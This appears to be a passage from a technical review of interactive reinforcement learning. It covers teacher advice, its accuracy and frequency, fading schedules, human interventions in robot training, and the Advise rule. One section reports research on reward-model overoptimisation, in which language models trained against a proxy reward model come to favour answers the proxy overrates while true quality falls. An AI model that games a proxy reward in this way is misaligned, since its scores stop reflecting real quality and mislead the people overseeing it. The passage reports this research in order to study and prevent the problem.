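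If the advised action is the best one, the robot loses nothing by ignoring the others while the advice lasts. It can still run into trouble later if it overestimates the value of actions it has not tried. Knox and Stone (2010) saw how this happens in the Mountain Car task in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. They first had people train TAMER agents, then used the learned predictions of human feedback to guide an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

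Every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so if the agent's value estimates start at 0, following good advice makes the advised action look worse than the untried ones. Low starting values helped here, as they did for Torrey and Taylor. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining human feedback with reinforcement learning, and nearly all worked better when the estimates started at about −120, slightly below what a good policy earns. The unadvised agent did better starting from 0.

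Ilhan and colleagues tested the effect of extra advice in a grid task by raising the advice budget from 5,000 steps to 50,000, half of all the training steps. Every 100 steps, they scored the agent over five episodes without the teacher. Agents that took all their advice at the start did reasonably well with the small budget, but their scores collapsed with the large one. Bad advice cannot explain the result, because the teacher always recommended the shortest path to the goal. Agents that asked only when they were uncertain or the state was new used less of the budget and largely avoided the problem.

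The researchers attribute the harm from too much advice to the agent's lack of experience with its own choices. Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest estimate in the next state, which may belong to an action the agent has never tried there. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads back to earlier states until the agent tries the action and discovers the error. A teacher who controls every step prevents the agent from trying it.

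The harm was milder in the five simplified Atari games, where the researchers raised the budget from 50,000 to 250,000. The table shows the resulting change for agents that took all their advice at the start.

| Game | Change in average score over training | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | −24% | −7% |
| Breakout | −3% | +12% |
| Freeway | −28% | −18% |
| Seaquest | −27% | −1% |
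| Space Invaders | −16% | 0% |

Five times as much advice was usually worse than a moderate amount but still better than none. In most games, the extra advice delayed learning more than it lowered the final result. The 12% gain in Breakout means little because scores varied so much between runs. In Space Invaders, the delay cancelled the whole benefit of the smaller budget, and the average over training fell back to that of an unadvised agent. The heavily advised agents did not finish clearly below the unadvised one in any game, and in Seaquest they scored 32 against the unadvised agent's 5.

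Spacing out the advice reduced the damage. Some agents received advice on a random half of their steps until the budget ran out, and chose their own actions on the other half. With the larger budget, their average score over training fell by only about 6% in both Seaquest and Space Invaders.

### Agents that depend on the teacher

An agent can also learn values that are right only while the teacher keeps helping. This can happen to the table-wiping robot because SARSA learns from the teacher's choices as well as the robot's own. Suppose the robot, left alone in some awkward state, would finish the job 10% of the time. If a teacher takes over on half of the visits and always succeeds, the robot finishes on 55% of visits, and its estimates reflect that higher rate. After the teacher leaves, the robot may keep heading for a state from which it usually fails. Q-learning is less prone to this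 error because it updates from the agent's highest-valued next action, even if the teacher chooses a different one.

Researchers who train language models face the same problem when they add hints to difficult questions. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures dependence by asking how much more likely the model is to produce a given correct answer with the hint than without it. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the correct answers the model gives with the hint, is the hint reliance ρ. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and p the success rate without it, then:

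ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

Here D measures how far the hint changes which correct answers the model gives. Because D cannot be negative, it follows that:

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

Suppose a model solves 80% of questions with hints. If its reliance ρ is 0.5, it must solve at least 49% without them. If ρ is 2, the guaranteed minimum drops to 11%. The model might do better, since a hint that only steers it from one correct method to another also raises ρ.

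Training with advice does not always make a learner dependent on it. *QuestA* (2025) compared two versions of a small language model trained on the same mathematics problems, only one of which was given partial solutions as hints during training. Neither received hints in the tests. The version trained with hints averaged 63.3% on a set of difficult benchmarks, against 60.4% for the version trained without them and 53.1% for the model before training. The hints probably helped because a model that fails every attempt at a problem gets no reward to learn from, whereas a hint lets it succeed sometimes.

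A small amount of early advice can also have lasting benefits. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) had a simulated robot arm sort objects by shape and colour. They warn that a learner given too much advice never learns about the alternatives, but their experiment used very little. The robot took 900 random actions, followed 100 pieces of advice and then trained alone for 300 episodes. Robots advised by people collected 59% more total reward than unadvised ones, and those advised by a trained agent collected 64% more.

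One human trainer gave almost perfect advice, and the reward of the robot they advised dropped some episodes after the advice ended. This could mean that the robot had come to depend on the advice, but it was a single run. The robot recovered and collected more reward overall than one whose trainer had started with wrong advice.

### Human interventions in robot training

Robots trained with live human corrections provide a stricter test, because a person can perform much of the task during training. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues taught robot arms tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. For most tasks, an operator watched the robot and could take over with a 3D mouse at any time. The robot began with 20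 to 30 demonstrations and received a reward only when an image classifier classified the task as complete. It stored its own actions and the operator's, and learned from both by reinforcement learning.

Luo and colleagues tracked the intervention rate, the share of steps when the operator controlled the robot. The operator took over for long stretches at first, then made shorter corrections as the robot improved, and the rate eventually fell to 0%. In the final tests, usually 100 trials per task, the robots succeeded every time. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

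For comparison, the team gave similar numbers of corrections to robots that learned by imitating people instead of by maximising reward. Those robots succeeded on about 50% of trials, and their intervention rate did not fall steadily. They took 9.6 seconds per task on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the robots that maximised reward. People kept rescuing failing attempts during training, so the success rate was higher than the imitating robots could have achieved alone, and a researcher who looked only at the training curve could easily miss their dependence on help.

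The corrections were still necessary for some tasks. When the team replaced them with 200 demonstrations given before training, the success rate fell from 100% to 48% for the memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object in the pan.

Luo and colleagues warn against persistently making long interventions that end in success. They report that this makes the robot overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable. A likely cause is that long takeovers fill the robot's memory with human actions that led to success but few of its own actions from the same situations. A neural network generalises between similar actions, so it may assign some of the human actions' high value to the robot's clumsier movements. The team found that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore.

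*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives operators a procedure based on similar experience. They complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they let it explore within safety limits until time runs out. If it fails five episodes in a row, they give one more complete demonstration. Letting the robot explore was often more effective than frequent guidance. The procedure comes from observation during training, and operators could not follow it strictly.

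A learning algorithm can also limit the effect of an intervention. *Q-OIL* (2026) starts from an analysis of how people correct robots, which found that human corrections are often suboptimal and can conflict with what the robot has learned. The method treats each correction as a bonus that encourages the robot to try the corrected action. It stops the bonus from spreading to states where nobody intervened, so the robot does not learn to value the states that led to the correction. In simulated and real tasks, the robots learned faster and needed less human effort.

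### When accurate advice does harm

In the table-wiping experiment by Cruz and colleagues, perfect advice at every step did no visible harm. But they measured reward while the advice continued, so a robot that obeyed the advice without learning anything would have scored just as well.

If perfect advice never stops, there is no reason to expect harm. If it stops, the outcome depends on whether the agent has practised enough to correct its own estimates. The robots trained by Luo and colleagues had practised enough, but the heavily advised agents in the grid task had not. Advice that is slightly worse than the best policy can do harm even during training, because an agent that nearly always follows it rarely tries anything better.

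Advice can do the most harm to an agent that could have learned the task alone. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned near-optimal behaviour by themselves in a simple version of the video game Kangaroo. The researchers then added a rule that the agent should go up whenever it was on a ladder. The rule is probably right most of the time, but the agent learned much less well with it. In a block-stacking task, by contrast, an agent that asked an expert for advice only when it was uncertain did better than one without advice.

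Good advice can also become bad when the task changes. When people moved the target or forced a gripper open, the robots trained by Luo and colleagues tracked the target or picked the object up again. The team credits the robots' own exploration, which had exposed them to bad grips and other situations outside the demonstrations. The team showed individual recoveries but gave no success rates for heavily and lightly guided robots, so the results don't show how much guidance a robot can have before it loses this ability.

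### Training too long against a reward model

With a reward model, over-training can be severe even when there is little human feedback, because the agent can train against the model's scores for as long as the designer likes. The longer it trains, the more it favours answers that the model scores highly by mistake.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a simulated teacher. A large reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for human judges and chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models, then trained language models to score well on a proxy. Because the gold model had supplied the original judgements, they could use it to score the results throughout training.

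The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The comparisons contained no mistakes by the gold model's standard, since the preferred answer was always the one that model scored higher. Accurate feedback therefore did not prevent over-training, because the proxy still had to estimate scores for answers outside its training data.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far training had changed the language model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every answer with the same probability as before and grows as these probabilities change. With d as its square root, the gold score followed one of two formulas:

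choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The first method picks whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest, without changing the language model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

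More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were little better than chance, and training against them brought little gain. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training the proxies on the same comparisons four times did not. A larger language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, so the limit came mainly from the proxy.

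Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the variance of true quality. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so each extra point on the proxy adds only 0.75 points of true quality on average. True quality still never falls, so the decline must come from some other kind of noise or error, as Gao and colleagues point out. The error may be systematic, such as a proxy that always overrates a certain style of answer.

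Newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences used as a substitute for true quality. Smaller models relied especially strongly on answer length, but correcting for it did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

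The 2022 experiment left open how much training a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a formula. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

The logarithm appears because optimisation resembles picking the best item from a random sample. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m answers exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations. Comparing every pair of m answers takes about M = m²/2 comparisons, so log m is roughly proportional to log M. Gains therefore grow slowly however well the designer uses the data.

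The formula also gives a stopping rule, which is that K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K wastes some of the feedback, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times as much feedback justifies only about 1.6 times as much divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to the formula, it would rise by about 25%.

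Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a large gold model and three sizes of proxy. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the judgements. The results rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or its square root, but for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy, and they took all the preferences from a model. The exact budget for reinforcement learning from real people is therefore still uncertain.

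### Fading the advice out

A designer can reduce the trainer's influence gradually. Knox and Stone did this in three of their eight TAMER+RL methods, multiplying the influence by 0.98 after each episode. One of the three used reward shaping and another used action biasing. In the third, later called control sharing, the agent took the trainer's preferred action with probability p and otherwise chose for itself.

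In control sharing, p started at 1, so the agent could not explore in the first episode. It halved about every 34 episodes, falling to 13% after 100 episodes and below 1% after 228. Over all 500 training episodes, the advice was equivalent to about 50 fully advised episodes. The researchers measured final performance over the last 100 episodes, when the trainer's influence was below 0.04% of its starting level, so those scores show what the agent could do almost entirely alone.

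With low starting values, all three fading methods beat unadvised agents on both total and final reward. Only one method without fading did the same, and none of the four worst methods used fading. Most of the successful methods also beat unadvised agents that had trained for twice as long. The eight methods differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of fading. Action biasing earned the most reward over training, perhaps because it nudged the agent's choices instead of overriding them.

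A fixed schedule can fade advice too quickly for an agent that is still struggling or too slowly for one that has already learned. It also assumes the trainer is only there at the start. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) let the trainer step in at any time by fading the advice separately in different parts of the task. The agent keeps a number between 0 and 1 for each feature it uses to describe a situation. The number rises when the trainer is active and the feature is present, and decays when the trainer is inactive. To decide how much influence the trainer should have, the agent averages the numbers for the features present in its current situation, giving more weight to stronger features.

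If the average is 0.9, the trainer has 90% of the maximum influence there, but might have only 5% in a part of the task with no recent training. In Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task, agents that learned this way did better than unadvised ones, whether training began immediately or after 20 to 25 episodes. Even the least successful group in the pole-balancing task earned almost twice as much reward as the unadvised agents. However, each condition had only three training sessions, all with one of the researchers as the trainer. The method also has more settings to choose, including how quickly influence builds up and decays.

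*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) applies fading to language models, with a separate schedule for each problem. The model loses all the hints for a problem after a set number of attempts, which is higher for problems that start with more hints. At four attempts per hint, for example, a problem with three hints would have none after 12 attempts. Because the schedule depends on the number of attempts, a hard problem can lose its hints before the model has learned to solve it. The model may then fail every time and get nothing to learn from.

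Agents that store advice also need to rely on it less over time, or the teacher will keep influencing them after it stops advising. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the student gradually reduces its use of stored advice so that it can eventually outperform its teacher. When the teacher is too uncertain, it can suggest an action but withhold the explanation that the student would otherwise store.

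### Advising at random and stopping early

Under probabilistic advice, the teacher advises, or the agent obeys, with a fixed probability below 1, so the agent keeps exploring throughout training. Reducing this probability, L, from 1 to 0.9 gives the table-wiping robot some chance to try every action. At 0.5, the robot tries each action it would otherwise neglect about 7 times per 1,000 visits to a state.

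The drawback is that the agent rarely follows the teacher for long without a break. At L = 0.9, the chance of receiving advice on 20 steps in a row is 12%, and at L = 0.5 it is about one in a million. These interruptions matter little if the agent can manage the unadvised steps, but a beginner in the grid task often couldn't, so random advice worked badly there. A designer can avoid the interruptions by randomly choosing whole episodes for the teacher to guide and leaving the agent alone in the others. The agent then makes more of its beginner's mistakes in the unadvised episodes, which may be unacceptable on a real robot.

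The simplest remedy is to stop the advice early. For a teacher's advice, the best way to decide when to stop is to check the agent's score in occasional episodes without help. These episodes use up training time, and a physical robot can damage something while nobody corrects it. A falling intervention rate also suggests that the agent needs less help and is easier to measure, but the rate can fall because the operator has grown tired or less strict.

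A reward model's proxy score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall, so the designer cannot use it to detect the decline. The designer needs fresh judgements from people, or from a more reliable model, on answers produced at several points in training. Many systems instead penalize the agent for KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty that is too strong therefore prevents some real improvement, and the designer still needs some measure of true quality to set it.

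## Random mistakes in advice, and how often it is given

Most of the experiments so far tested how much advice an agent should get from a teacher who was nearly always right. But teachers also make mistakes, and random errors are the simplest kind to study. An agent can average them out if it collects several judgements on the same action, but if it obeys each piece of advice as it arrives, it acts on every error.

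### The Advise rule

Griffith and colleagues worked out how much an agent should trust a teacher when it knows the teacher's accuracy, C. In their algorithm, Advise, the agent takes an action and the teacher may then label it "right" or "wrong".

Suppose one action in one state has collected u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels. If the action is good, the teacher says "right" with probability C each time, so the chance of this record is proportional to Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ. If the action is bad, "right" is a mistake, and the chance is proportional to Cᵛ(1 − C)ᵘ. Before any labels arrive, the agent considers good and bad equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good is then Cᵘ(1 − C)ᵛ divided by the sum of the two expressions. Cancelling the factors they share leaves only the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels, d = u − v:

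P(good) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

Opposite labels cancel, so ten "right" and seven "wrong" labels count the same as three "right" labels alone. With a surplus of 3, the probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.98 if C = 0.8, but 0.65 if C = 0.55.

Each extra label of surplus multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), which is 4 at C = 0.8 and 1.22 at C = 0.55. To be 95% confident, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes a surplus of 3 at C = 0.8 and 15 at C = 0.55. The surplus also grows more slowly with a less accurate teacher, because more of her labels cancel. It grows by 2C − 1 per label on average, which is 0.6 at C = 0.8 and 0.1 at C = 0.55. The agent therefore needs about 5 labels from the more accurate teacher, or about 150 from the less accurate one, to reach 95% confidence about a single action in a single state.

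| Accuracy (C) | Surplus needed for 95% confidence | Labels needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2–3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 150 |

The frequency of advice, L, determines how long the agent waits for these labels. If a teacher is right 80% of the time and labels one move in ten, the agent reaches 95% confidence after trying the action about 50 times. If the teacher is right 55% of the time, the agent needs about 150 tries, even if she labels every move.

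The rule assumes that errors are random, although Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. It also assumes that the agent knows C. The formula gives 0.5 for any surplus when C is 0.5, and it reverses the meaning of each label when C is below 0.5.

Labels mislead the agent when it assumes C is above 0.5 but the true value is below it. If the true value is 0.4, a good action's surplus falls by an average of 0.2 per label, so the agent grows more confident that the action is bad. This could happen with real people, whose evaluative advice was right only 48% of the time in the driving trial mentioned earlier. If both the true and assumed values are above 0.5, enough labels will identify the right action, although the agent will be too confident or too cautious along the way.

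### Combining the labels with the agent's own experience

In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a version of the rule that assumes only one action in each state is good, so a "right" label for one action counts against the others. Suppose Pac-Man can move in four directions, C is 0.8, and the only label so far is a "right" for moving left. That label alone gives left a probability of 0.57 and each other direction 0.14. If several actions could be good, the probabilities would be 0.35 and 0.22, so each label would have less effect.

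The agent also has its own probability that each action is best, based on the rewards it has earned. Griffith and colleagues obtained these probabilities from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a random value from each action's range many times and counts how often each action has the highest value.

Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent's own experience gives probabilities of 0.5 for up, 0.2 each for left and right, and 0.1 for down, labeling left as correct raises its probability to 0.5 and lowers that of up to 0.31. At C = 0.55, the same label would raise the probability of left only to 0.23.

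As the agent learns, its own probabilities become sharper and a label matters less. Suppose it has a 97% probability of going up and 1% for each of the other three directions. One label marking left as correct raises the probability of left only to about 4%. Three more labels for left than against it would still raise it to 39%, so repeated advice can outweigh a lot of experience.

A reviewer objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already reflect reliability. As C approaches 0.5, the labels give every action nearly the same probability, so multiplying by them has almost no effect. The agent's own probabilities are less exact because Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too quickly, and the researchers had to adjust its exploration by hand.

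### Results in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1. They compared Advise with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing over 300 games and averaged the results over 500 runs.

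The table shows total reward relative to an unadvised agent, which scores 0. (The headings of the paper's results table attach the values of L and C in the second and fourth settings to each other's results. The pairing below follows the paper's text and learning curves.)

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
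| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Advise gained more from correct labels on a tenth of the moves than from 55%-accurate labels on every move. No method clearly benefited from the 55%-accurate labels, but Advise lost almost nothing from them. In Pac-Man, the other three methods did worse with those labels than an agent with no teacher.

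Control sharing did worst because the agent regains control slowly after each label. A label sets the probability of following the teacher to 1, and the probability then falls by only 0.001 per step, so the agent needs about 1,000 steps without another label to regain full control. When labels arrive after every move, it hardly ever regains full control.

The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because the researchers gave it the true value of C. They tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept the same settings for poor feedback. To see how much this mattered, they tried different reward values for each label in action biasing. In Pac-Man at L = 0.5, a value of 1,000 worked well when C was 0.8. When C was 0.55, the same value made the agent perform far worse than one without advice, and the best value was zero, which amounts to ignoring the teacher. The best setting for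 action biasing therefore depends on C too, but a designer who knows C must still find that setting by trial.

The researchers then enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars and gave feedback in 33,360 states at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Advise still beat the unadvised agent. The other methods had almost no effect, because the larger game needed longer training and their settings made the teacher's influence fade too soon.

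Advise also worked fairly well when given the wrong C. With a true C of 0.8 and L of 0.5, an agent that assumed 0.55 learned little faster than an unadvised one, while an agent that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one given the correct value. Griffith and colleagues warn that this won't hold in general, especially when feedback is rare. An agent that trusts labels almost completely drops the best action after one mistaken "wrong" and returns to it only when later labels count against the alternatives. Those labels come quickly in a small game with a label on every other move, but may not come before training ends if feedback is rare. The researchers recommend a value slightly above the true C, which in practice requires a way to estimate C during learning.

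Their simulated teacher also had to know the one action that counted as correct in each state. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers subtracted an extra 10 points for all but one of them. Most tasks have no such adjustment, and Cederborg and colleagues found that a simulated teacher can then be less useful than a person, even if it agrees perfectly with its own policy. Their teacher knew one policy that always won at Pac-Man and criticised any move that departed from it, including moves that would also have won. Agents that learned from this teacher averaged 444 points on the easier board and 372 on the harder one, while agents that learned from the human volunteers averaged 462 and 413, perhaps because people approved of more than one winning strategy.

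### Advice that a robot obeys at once

Cruz and colleagues studied action advice in the table-wiping task, where the robot carries out a suggestion as soon as it arrives. For each combination of frequency (L), accuracy and obedience, they trained 100 robots and compared the rewards from the first 500 episodes. They first tried accuracies of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with L at 0.25, testing each accuracy at five levels of obedience from 0 to 1. They repeated these tests with L at 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then returned to L = 0.25 to test accuracies from 0.8 to 0.95.

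Perfect advice raised the reward far above that of an unadvised robot, even when the robot followed only a quarter of it. At C = 0.75, the robots did barely better than they would have done alone. Results were still similar to learning alone at C = 0.8, but came close to those with perfect advice at C = 0.95.

The frequency of advice (L) mattered much less than its accuracy (C). At a given accuracy, raising L from 0.25 to 1 brought no considerable improvement, and at C = 0.75 it slightly lowered the reward. When advice was poor, robots that obeyed it a quarter of the time did much better than fully obedient ones, but they did worse when advice was accurate. Refusing advice at random is a crude defence because it rejects good advice as often as bad.

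The results at C = 0.75 are weak, probably because the robot soon becomes better than its adviser. Once it has learned the task, it takes the action it rates highest on about 91% of steps. Advice that is right 75% of the time then replaces good moves with bad ones more often than it corrects bad moves, whereas advice at C = 0.95 still improves on the robot's own choices. Early in training, when the robot chooses badly, less accurate advice can also help, so the early gains at C = 0.75 may roughly cancel the later losses over the first 500 episodes.

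Mistake correcting avoids these losses if the teacher can recognise mistakes reliably. In earlier work reviewed by Harnack and colleagues, mistake correcting was less sensitive to the quality of advice than giving advice at alternating steps was.

### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

Cruz and colleagues observed that wrong advice often ended an attempt as well as wasting steps. As an illustration, suppose that an attempt takes 20 steps, that any wrong advice ends it, and that the robot obeys all advice and makes no mistakes of its own. The probability of wrong advice at each step is L(1 − C), so the probability of a clean run is:

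(1 − L(1 − C))²⁰

At L = 0.25 and C = 0.75, this is 0.28. With advice at every step, it falls to 0.003.

| Accuracy (C) | L = 0.25 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A frequent, accurate adviser can do as much damage as an infrequent, less accurate one. The robot has the same chance of a clean run with advice frequency L = 1 and accuracy C = 0.95 as with L = 0.25 and C = 0.8, because it receives wrong advice on 5% of steps in both cases. Lowering the robot's obedience has the same effect on this chance as lowering the frequency of advice.

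Longer tasks need more accurate advice. If advice is given at every step, an even chance of a run with no wrong advice requires C to be about 0.97 in a 20-step task and 0.993 in a 100-step task. The tolerable error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the task.

The illustration exaggerates the danger in the experiment. If every wrong suggestion had ended an attempt, reward at C = 0.75 would have fallen sharply as L rose from 0.25 to 1, but Cruz and colleagues saw only a slight decline. Much of the wrong advice must have only added a few steps, such as the robot moving its hand to the wrong side and back. How quickly errors compound therefore depends on how many the agent can undo.

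### Why the best performer may be a poor teacher

Cruz and colleagues compared three robots that had learned the table-wiping task alone and could serve as teachers. One specialist nearly always took the shorter of the task's two routes, and another preferred the longer one. The third, which they called the polymath, had used both about equally.

| Robot | Average reward per episode | Average visits per state | Standard deviation of visits |
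|---|---|---|---|
| Short-route specialist | 0.111 | 1,121 | 1,571 |
| Long-route specialist | −0.178 | 1,561 | 1,629 |
| Polymath | −0.004 | 1,308 | 948 |

The short-route specialist earned the most, but it had never visited some states. Its action values in those states were still the random numbers it had started with, so its advice there was little better than a guess. A beginner often wanders into such states and needs help getting out.

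When the short-route specialist taught with L = 0.25, learners earned only slightly more than unadvised robots, and after about 400 episodes the two groups earned similar rewards. Learners taught by the polymath improved faster and reached a higher reward. Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the robot whose visits are spread most evenly over the states, as measured by the standard deviation of its visit counts. They tested only one robot of each kind. A robot can also visit every state equally often without learning to act well in any of them, so its performance should be checked too.

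The comparison shows why a teacher's accuracy depends on the learner. Suppose a specialist is always right on its own route and picks one of the seven actions at random elsewhere. If the learner spends a fifth of its time elsewhere, the advice is right about 83% of the time, which is close to the level at which advice stopped helping in the table-wiping task. The advice becomes more accurate as the learner improves and keeps to the route. The teacher also gives the same bad advice whenever the learner returns to the same unfamiliar state, so its mistakes aren't random.

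In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) point out a problem besides poor coverage. A teacher's estimate of an action's value assumes that the learner will carry on as the teacher would. In Pac-Man, a risky move may be best for an expert who can follow it up but fatal for a beginner. An ideal teacher would recommend moves that turn out well on average, whatever the learner does next.

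In one experiment, six agents learned to play Pac-Man, and each then advised beginner students on every fourth step, up to 1,000 times. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors. The sixth used R-learning, which measures an action's value by how far its rewards exceed the long-run average. The R-learning agent played significantly worse than the others, but it was almost as good a teacher as the best of them and improved the scores of all five types of student. A Q-learning teacher with a discount factor of 0.2 significantly harmed students that had the same discount factor.

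Fachantidis and colleagues tested 30 more Q-learning teachers that differed only in their experience. Those whose own scores varied less, relative to their average, tended to teach better, with a correlation of about 0.3. The correlation between average score and teaching was also about 0.3, but fell just short of statistical significance. The results support looking at steadiness as well as average score, though neither predicts teaching ability well.

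### Why repetition helps one agent and not another

Advise gained from labels that were right 80% of the time, while the table-wiping robot gained almost nothing from suggestions of similar accuracy, even though it had better information. If wrong suggestions are spread evenly over the other six actions, a suggestion at C = 0.75 makes the named action 18 times as likely to be correct as any particular alternative. A label at C = 0.8 changes the odds by a factor of only 4.

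The results differ because the agents use advice differently. A label arrives after the action, so a wrong label cannot cause that action, and Advise combines it with all the earlier labels before the agent chooses again. The table-wiping robot acts on each suggestion, so a wrong one causes a wrong move. It keeps no record of earlier suggestions, so each new suggestion for the same state is another chance to make a mistake.

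Suppose instead that the robot stored the suggestions for each state and followed the most common one. With five suggestions at C = 0.75 and errors spread evenly, the most common suggestion would be right about 96% of the time, slightly above the 0.95 accuracy that gave nearly the same results as perfect advice. At L = 0.25, the robot would need about 20 visits to a state to collect five suggestions.

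More frequent advice therefore affects the two kinds of agent differently. If the agent pools advice and errors are random, each extra piece adds information as long as the adviser does better than chance. If the agent obeys immediately, extra advice improves its moves only when the adviser is more accurate than the agent, so the adviser must be more accurate as the agent learns.

Newer methods can pool advice even in tasks where the same state seldom recurs. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) trained a neural network to turn the last 16 states into a short list of numbers, so that situations calling for similar actions get similar lists. The agent stores each piece of advice with its list. When it has no new advice, it finds the most similar stored situations and takes a majority vote of their advice, or an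 average if actions are continuous. It ignores the result if the stored advice disagrees too much.

This keeps the agent from repeating one stored wrong suggestion on every visit. Liang and Cruz tested advisers that gave advice on half of the steps and were right either always or 90% of the time. They report that agents learned faster early on than with other ways of using advice, especially in tasks that were more complex or where the agent couldn't observe everything. The new method also changes how the agent compares situations and lets it reuse advice for longer, so the gains don't show how much the vote itself contributes. A vote also doesn't help if the adviser makes the same error every time in similar situations.

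### From small tasks to robot arms

Reviewers of the Advise paper questioned whether its games were too easy, and one asked for results with feedback on fewer than 1% of moves. Griffith and colleagues replied that they had designed the games to test how robust the method was under different kinds of feedback. The larger version of Frogger gives some evidence that Advise scales up, but it is still a grid with a few discrete moves.

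The calculations in this section apply to larger tasks whenever their assumptions hold, but the thresholds do not. The point at which advice began to help the table-wiping robot depended on the robot's rate of exploration, the length of the task and how many mistakes it could undo. Cruz and colleagues note that in continuous tasks, small errors in translating a person's advice into the robot's actions could build up over time. Evidence on advice accuracy in such tasks is still limited. Liang and Cruz included a simulated four-legged robot with eight continuous controls, but their less accurate adviser was still right 90% of the time.

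There is more evidence on how often to give advice, and it shows that the table-wiping result does not generalize. Part of the reason is that Cruz and colleagues scored their robots while still giving them advice, which can change the scores a lot. In the partly hidden version of the four-legged task, one of Liang and Cruz's agents earned a reward of about 2,500 per episode during training with advice, but about 1,400 when it acted alone afterwards.

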